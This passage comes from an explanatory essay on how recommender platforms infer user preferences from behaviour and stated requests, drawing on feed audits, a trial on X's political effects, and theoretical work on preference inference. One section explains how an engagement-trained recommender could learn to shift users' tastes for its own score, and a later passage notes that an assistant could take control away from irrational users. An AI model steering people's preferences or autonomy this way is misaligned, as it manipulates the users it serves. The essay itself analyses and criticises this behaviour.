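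There seems to be no published audit yet of whether Instagram or Threads follows people's written requests. *Curating your Feed* (2026), a trial registered in July and due to run until the end of 2027, will study the effects of teaching and encouraging Instagram users to curate their feeds. The method Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok could test more directly whether a platform follows requests. Researchers could copy one account's history to two new accounts, enter a written request on only one of them, and compare the feeds. They could easily check a request about baseball by counting videos, but to check a request for less stressful news, they would need to ask the person who made it whether the news had become less stressful.

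### How X's feed changed political views

A feed can also change people's minds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American X users to either the ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the trial, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the ranking on and switching it off.

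The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and similar people who kept the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
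| Did not have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences for switching the ranking on are statistically significant, and none of those for switching it off are. A shortage of participants doesn't explain the lack of significant results for switching it off, because 3,759 people had started on the ranked feed and only 1,206 on the chronological one. Across all the questions about policies and current events combined, switching the ranking on moved opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This is a small change, but it happened over only seven weeks. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change detectably. The effect on opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, not Democrats.

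Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lack of a reversal to the accounts that people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, even in their chronological feeds, the share of posts by conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn off the ranking still follow the accounts they found through it, so they continue to see posts from those accounts.

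This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly, because no participant had the ranking switched on and then off again. Participants had also chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they want to control what they see.

The trial measured political views, not what people want to see in general. It also can't show whether people changed their minds because they met good arguments or because they saw one side more often. But the ranked feed did influence which accounts people followed, and following an account is a deliberate choice about what to see. The audits of X by Milli and colleagues and by Epstein and colleagues compared the ranked feed with posts from accounts that people followed. If the ranking had already influenced whom they followed, those comparisons may understate its effect.

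The finding also suggests a limit to the non-profiled feeds that European law requires large platforms to offer. A person can switch to a chronological feed and still see the results of years of recommendations.

### Why a system might gain by changing people

Nothing in the trial shows that X's ranking system had learned to change people's opinions. In theory, though, a system trained to increase engagement can succeed by changing people's tastes as well as by learning them.

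Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has a 30% chance of finishing a cooking video and a 15% chance of finishing a video of a political quarrel. If a system shows her whichever she is more likely to finish each evening, she sees only cooking and finishes about 30 videos in 100 evenings. Now suppose that 20 evenings of quarrels would give her a taste for them and raise her chance of finishing one to 60%. If the system showed her only quarrels, she would finish about 3 in the first 20 evenings and 48 in the next 80, for a total of 51, compared with 15 if her tastes had not changed. She would also be easier to predict, because the system's best guess about which video she would finish would be right 60% of the time instead of 30%.

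This can happen without any engineer planning it. A system trained to maximise only tonight's viewing has no incentive to accept 20 evenings of low viewing, but one trained to maximise viewing over several months could learn by trial and error that those evenings lead to more viewing overall.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) studает this incentive in a simulation that compares an ordinary recommender with one penalized for shifting users' preferences. The table shows how well each recommender's choices suited the simulated users; higher scores are better.

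| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had after the recommender influenced them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only current engagement would prefer the recommender without the penalty, because it scores highest on the preferences it helped to create. Its recommendations had almost no value when judged by users' original preferences. The penalty reduced the score on current preferences by about 30%, but with it the recommendations suited users by all three standards.

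The simulated users' tastes changed according to rules the researchers chose, so the result shows what a recommender might do if people's tastes were that easy to change, but not how easy they are to change. Gauthier and colleagues studied real people, but did not measure whether those people became more predictable. To find out, researchers could ask people what they want to see, then randomly assign them to different feeds for several months. They could then test whether the platform's predictions had improved because it had more data about these people or because their tastes had narrowed.

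Even if feeds change people's tastes, the change is not always bad. Newspapers, teachers and friends all change what people want, and few adults would wish to keep the tastes they had at fifteen. A listener who discovers jazz through a radio programme hasn't lost anything, even if she would have rejected jazz the day before. Judging every recommendation by a person's original preferences would count much of what people learn as harm.

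This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all influence, but it is less convincing for the woman and the quarrels. A friend who recommends jazz usually hopes she will enjoy it, and she can ask why the friend suggested it. The recommender chose quarrels because they raised its score, whether or not they were good for her. Newspapers have also long profited from their readers' habits, but they couldn't print a different front page for each reader and keep adjusting it until that reader came back more often.

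If the app now asked the woman whether she wanted more political quarrels, she could honestly say yes, and a satisfaction survey would register the change as a success. A saved list of her instructions might show that she had asked for less politics a year earlier. The app could show her that request and ask whether she still agrees with it. It shouldn't hold her to the request, since she may have good reasons for changing her mind.

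## What the cases have in common and where they differ

If an app has given a woman a taste for political arguments, its guesses about what she wants will match what she says she wants. That match would count as a success in the table below, which compares each guess with whatever the researchers took to be the right answer.

| Signal and study | Checked against | Agreement found | Did it hold for new people? | What people had agreed to |
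|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on a document, Kelly and Belkin | Whether searchers saved it | 27.6 seconds if saved, 25.6 if not | No clear pattern to test | A study with assigned searches |
| Activity on Facebook Reels, Meta | Viewers' survey answers | 71.5% right; always answering "no" would score about 61% | Probably; ratings also rose in a live test | Using Facebook |
| Predicted engagement on Twitter, Milli and colleagues | Posts people said they wanted | People slightly preferred the ranked feed but wanted its political posts less | Not tested | Using Twitter, then a paid audit |
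| Scowling, Barrett and colleagues | Whether people were angry | A scowl in about 25% of angry moments | Expressions vary between people | Many separate studies |
| Pulse in daily life, Kunc and colleagues | Reports of intense emotion | F1 score of 0.46, the same as guessing | No | A paid study |
| Brain activity, Koutroumpas and colleagues | Labels in a shopping dataset | 55% at best; guessing scores 50% | Barely (53%) | Laboratory sessions |
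| Mouse and gaze, Chang and colleagues | Choice between two chatbot answers | 64%; guessing scores about 50% | Not tested | Paid tasks with a webcam |
| Gaze on pictures, Papadopoulos and colleagues | Choice between two pictures | 68%; guessing scores 50% | Yes | A laboratory study |
| Screen activity, Shaikh and colleagues | Participants' verdicts on the guesses | 79% judged true | Tested on five people | Installing the program |
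| Phone data, Radway and colleagues | Participants' verdicts on the guesses | 48.8% accurate | Tested on 465 people | Permissions given for the study |

In at least seven of these ten cases, the researchers could score the guesses only by asking people questions. Most participants also knew they were being recorded, which users of a large platform may not think about. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public notice updated in June 2026, tells users that an AI system selects and ranks their reels, and that the system's models and input signals change frequently. Someone who read the notice in June couldn't tell from it which signals the system would use in December.

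### Which numbers can be compared

Meta's 71.5% and the 64% for mouse and gaze are both shares of correct guesses, but their baselines differ. It is fairer to compare how much a guess changes the odds. A pick by Meta's model multiplies the odds that a viewer wants a video by about 2.7. When two options are equally likely beforehand, 68% accuracy multiplies the odds by 2.1 (68 divided by 32), 64% by 1.8, and 55% by 1.2.

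Even on this scale, a figure may be low because the question is hard rather than because the signal is poor. Two answers from good chatbots can be hard to choose between, while a feed may contain many videos that a viewer plainly doesn't want.

The figures for screen activity and phone data measure something else, because the systems chose which guesses to make. A cautious system could score 100% by guessing only that each participant sometimes uses a computer. Radway and colleagues' app picked statements that seemed sensitive and specific, which are harder to get right. The gap between 79% for screen activity and 48.8% for phone data therefore doesn't show that screen activity reveals more about users.

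An F1 score depends on how common each answer is, so it can't be compared with an accuracy figure from a different task. Milli and colleagues' result is the average difference between two feeds, so it doesn't show how often Twitter was right about a single post. Even two accuracy figures for the same signal can differ if one comes from artificially balanced data, like the clicks that Kim and colleagues used.

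The cases provide the least evidence about new people. Chang and colleagues found that the pointer and the eyes tended to move together for nearly every worker, so some of what their model relied on probably applies to other people too. But two people whose pointers follow their eyes equally closely may still read the answers they like in different ways.

### Why the same behaviour fits opposite preferences

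More data would improve many of these guesses, but behavioural data has a limit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation couldn't work out from that alone what the person wants.

Behaviour depends on what people want and also on how well they turn their wants into actions, and the observer sees neither. A different assumption about one can always make up for a different assumption about the other. Take the man who watches videos until two every morning:

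| What he wants | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| To watch videos | He does what he wants | Watches until two |
| To sleep | He gives in to each new video | Watches until two |

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds strong cards and calls a bet by a confident opponent, Bob. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and judge from his confidence that he probably will. These aims are opposite, but either would lead her to call.

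Armstrong and Mindermann show that the observer can't work out what the man wants by choosing the simplest explanation of his behaviour. One very simple explanation is that he wants, at every moment, to do exactly what he does. Another is that he wants nothing and just behaves that way. Any computer program that predicts his behaviour can be turned into either explanation with a few extra lines. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic explanation would probably need a longer program, because it has to specify his weaknesses, such as how much harder he finds it to stop when he is tired. They also show that reversing a realistic explanation, so that he wants the opposite and always chooses what he wants least, makes it hardly any longer.

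The observer can break the tie only by assuming something about how wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative, because observation alone can't supply them. The observer might assume that people mostly do what they want and make only random mistakes. This works for someone who occasionally opens the wrong video, but not for someone who makes the same mistake every night. The observer could instead assume that people are prone to a particular mistake, such as impatience, or that some acts, such as pressing "not interested", show what people want more reliably than others do.

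Asking the man what he wants doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because answering is also behaviour. If he says he wants to stop, a stubborn observer could suppose he only wants to sound responsible. To believe him, we have to assume that people usually mean what they say. People could hardly talk to each other without that assumption, but we can't prove it from any record of behaviour.

People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions. In practice, a company can't find out whether watch time was the right thing to collect by collecting more of it. Even when someone wants a video, the company may not know why. Meta found that a match with viewers' interests depends on audio, production style, mood and motivation as well as topic, so someone who replays a cooking video may be doing so for the music.

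### A user with an impulsive and a reflective side

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan adopt one such assumption and work out its consequences. They suppose that a user has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. They count only the reflective side's wants as what the user really wants. They compare the user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

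Suppose a woman opens a feed. While she is interested, each item is worth v to her reflective side, and after each item there is a probability q that she stays interested. Every item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Once she loses interest she would like to leave, but each item has a probability p of tempting her impulsive side to watch another. On average:

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

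welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she watches while interested, and the second covers those she watches only because she is tempted. With the invented values v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.9, she is interested in ten items on average and gains 2 from each. The table shows what happens if the company makes its items more tempting and changes nothing else.

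| Probability that an item tempts her to continue (p) | Average items watched | Her welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |

Her sessions nearly triple in length while almost all the benefit to her disappears. If p rises above about 0.952, she can expect opening the app to leave her worse off, so she stops using it. The company would see her sessions grow steadily longer and then suddenly stop. In the model, this happens even though the company wants her to be happy, because it takes longer sessions as a sign that she is.

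Sometimes that reading is correct. If the company makes its items interesting for longer, q rises, her sessions get longer and her welfare increases. But p and q have the same effect on session length. A feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 produces the same pattern of session lengths as one with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, averaging 14 items. Her welfare is 16 with the more interesting feed and 1 with the more tempting one.

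The company could tell these feeds apart by running a survey after each session and checking whether satisfaction keeps rising as sessions get longer or eventually falls. According to the model's formulas, a 30-item session leaves her about 39 better off on average with the more interesting feed and about 6 worse off with the more tempting one.

The most tempting items can also be more enjoyable, in which case pursuing engagement may help the user up to a point and harm her beyond it. Sessions can become worse for her even without temptation, as when a feed offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

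The model gives some support to Meta's use of return visits, because the user's reflective side decides whether to open the app. But a return visit shows only that she expects to gain something. She would come back to every feed in the table, including the one worth only 1 to her. The model also assumes that she correctly predicts how long she will stay, but people who open an app at midnight for five minutes often stay longer.

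### Behaviour as better evidence than talk

Acting on a preference usually takes more money, time or effort than stating it. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 so that economists could study demand through what people buy, without making claims about their minds. Several cases favour inferring preferences from behaviour. For example, people tend to overstate what they would pay, and Netflix members tended to praise documentaries but watch silly films. Zhao and colleagues also got more positive actions by predicting actions instead of ratings.

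The revealed preference argument works best when people knowingly give something up for what they choose. Someone who buys a coat has seen the price and could have kept the money. Someone whose pulse rises hasn't chosen anything, and someone who lingers on a video may not have compared it with an alternative. The argument therefore gives less support for inferring wants from passive signals than its name suggests. The idea that engagement reveals what people want is also hard to reconcile with the old rules on Reels, whose picks were only slightly better than chance, and with the unwanted political posts on Twitter.

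Even deliberate choices can mislead about what people want. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that economists had exaggerated how hard it is to learn about preferences by asking and underestimated how hard it is to learn about them from behaviour. In a later example, Sen describes a dinner guest who would like an apple but politely leaves the last one in the basket. If there had been two, the guest would have taken one. Someone who recorded only the choices would conclude that the guest preferred to go without an apple when there was one but not when there were two.

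A defender of revealed preference can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options. The choices are then consistent, but an observer has to know about table manners to see that. A company that sees someone skip a video may lack that kind of knowledge, and the easiest way to get it would be to ask the person.

### Letting considered statements decide

People's statements can deserve priority even if people are poor at predicting their own behaviour. When the man who watches until two says he wants to stop, he is saying how he wants to live, not predicting what he will do. Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports his wish to stop, but only because they assume from the start that a person's reflective side is right.

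This view explains what is wrong when YouTube keeps recommending videos like the ones a user has rejected, or when TikTok treats a gambler's lapse as renewed interest in betting. It also explains why the political posts on Twitter looked like a failure even though the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the site.

It is harder to reconcile with the evidence on people's answers, such as choice blindness and the film ratings that changed within weeks. Ranking Twitter posts by stated preference also made feeds more one-sided, so following what people say they want can have results that others have reason to regret.

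Few of the answers in these cases were "considered", either. Viewers can tap a number under a video in a second, without thinking about how they want to spend the evening. The woman whose feed gave her a taste for quarrels may be equally sincere before and after the change, and this view doesn't determine which of her statements should count.

### Treating both as noisy evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to combine statements and behaviour. They write about robots, whose owners might give an instruction, correct a movement or press the off switch. They treat each of these as a choice that is more likely the better it serves what the person wants:

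P(choice) is proportional to e^(β × value of the choice)

The number β measures how closely a type of act follows the person's wants. If β is zero, the person is choosing at random and the observer learns nothing. A calm answer might have a higher β than a long look. If the errors in the two are independent, the observer can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. In the invented news app, 30% of articles were liked, and a long read multiplied the odds of liking by 2.4. If answers are right nine times in ten, a "no" divides the odds by 9. So if a reader spends a long time on an article and then says she disliked it, the chance that she liked it is about 10%.

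The observer also has to know what else the person could have done. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that stopping seemed better to them. Someone who finishes a video might otherwise have watched a different one, talked to someone or slept. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about the options can make the inference worse.

The same calculation can help a system decide what to ask. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, the robot did best by asking for demonstrations when it knew little and for comparisons between two options later.

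All this requires values for β, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone can't supply them. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) get around this by assuming that one signal is reliable. They studied Twitter notifications and assumed that nobody who pressed "See less often" on a notification valued it. Using this as an anchor, they estimated how strongly other actions indicate value, starting from a 50% chance that the user valued the notification.

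| What the user did | Estimated chance that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 65% |
| Stayed more than 6 seconds | 80% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 95% |

The estimates depend on how the model relates users' actions to each other. People often clicked on a notification before rejecting it, probably because they needed to see the post first. A version of the model that ignored this connection treated clicks as a bad sign and put the chance that a user valued a clicked notification at 32%. Milli, Belli and Hardt also explain that a "favourite" would be a poor anchor because people use it to bookmark posts or end conversations.

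They did not compare their estimates with survey answers, although they suggest doing so. They also assumed that users valued none of the notifications that Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose. Later evidence about angry replies on X makes the 93% for replies look doubtful. If people who reply in anger rarely press "See less often", the model will wrongly count many of them as satisfied. Notifications may attract fewer angry replies than the main feed, though.

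The live tests on Reels and Kuaishou, where people gave better ratings afterwards, are the best support for combining people's answers with their behaviour. For predicting what someone would say about a particular video, this is the most convincing of these approaches because it allows for errors in both. It is harder to apply when there is no single preference to estimate. If the man enjoys his videos and regrets the habit, a system can estimate his enjoyment and his regret separately, but their average describes neither. Combining the evidence doesn't settle which of the two should count, and his considered statement is the better guide to that.

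### Benefit and expected use

A company doesn't automatically have the right to guess what users want or to act on the guess, even if it is correct. One argument for allowing inference is that most people never answer questions, and inference gives them something better suited to them without any effort on their part. Some people also find it hard to describe what they want. People expect many of these uses, much as regular customers expect a bookseller to remember their tastes. Refusing all inference has a drawback too, since participants in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred the ranked feed overall.

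These arguments are weaker when the use is unexpected. Interaxon's customers, for example, had little reason to think the company would train an AI model on their brain recordings. Even ordinary signals can reveal more than people expect. *My Mouse, My Rules* (2021) describes research that used mouse movements to identify individuals, infer their interests, and study frustration and anxiety. Expectations are also an unstable standard, because people will come to expect a company to use a signal if it does so for long enough.

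The benefit of a correct inference may also go to someone other than the user. If an app infers from a calendar that a woman is pregnant, the advertiser who sells her a pram may gain more than she does.

### Authority over one's own wants

A person can have authority over their wants by being the best witness to them or by having the final say about them. Evidence can undermine a person's claim to be the best witness, as the choice blindness experiments partly do, but it can't undermine their final say in the same way. A doctor may know better than a patient what an operation would achieve, but the patient can still refuse it.

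On this view, it was right that the health dashboard had to remove any panel a user disliked, even if the panel would have been useful. It is also a problem that YouTube keeps recommending videos that users have rejected, even if some users would have watched and enjoyed them.

The hardest cases are those in which people contradict themselves. The gambler rejected betting videos last month but is watching them tonight. Respecting his authority can't mean obeying whichever act came last, but it could mean letting him decide which of his acts the app should treat as instructions. For example, he could say that his rejection should stand until he withdraws it.

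Armstrong and Mindermann show why serving people's preferences isn't enough to protect this authority. If an assistant's only aim is to satisfy an irrational person's preferences, it can often do this better by taking control away from that person. It might also push people towards wants that are easier to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their mathematics does not yet capture self-determination or mental integrity, so a system could meet their mathematical standards well while ignoring both.

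### Freedom from being read

People can decline to answer a question, but they can't choose to stop producing bodily signals such as a pulse. *Digital Voodoo Dolls* (2021) points out that designers can build a model of a user without that person's explicit consent. This matters even when the company does nothing harmful with the model. For example, someone who looks at flats in another city may not have decided whether to leave a partner, and may not want the idea recorded until they have. If adverts for removal firms then appear on a shared computer, the partner may find out before that decision is made.

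Friends and shopkeepers read people's faces every day, and few would call that a violation. But a company can keep a recording for years, while friends forget much of what they notice, and people can usually see that a friend is looking at them.

The concern about mental privacy is currently stronger for ordinary phone data than for systems such as the smartwatch model and the EEG classifiers, which can hardly infer anyone's mental state yet.

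### What better accuracy would settle

Accuracy matters most to the argument from benefit. If a shop can't tell from a customer's pulse which jacket he wants, ranking jackets by pulse brings him no benefit that could justify the intrusion. Measuring accuracy can also settle factual questions, such as whether a wristband detects moods or whether Reels shows people what interests them.

If a system could always predict how a person would answer when asked, it would not confuse a user with their daughter, as the app in the phone study did. That accuracy would also remove the argument that people know their own wants better than any system could.

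The system would still have to predict an answer to a particular question at a particular time. The man might say at noon that he wants to stop watching at eleven, and at midnight that he wants one more video. Predicting both answers perfectly would not by itself determine which one the system should follow, or give the company the final say over how he spends his night.

Better accuracy could further reduce users' freedom from being read. When an accurate statement made participants in the phone study uncomfortable, it was usually because the subject was private, and a more accurate system would produce more such statements.
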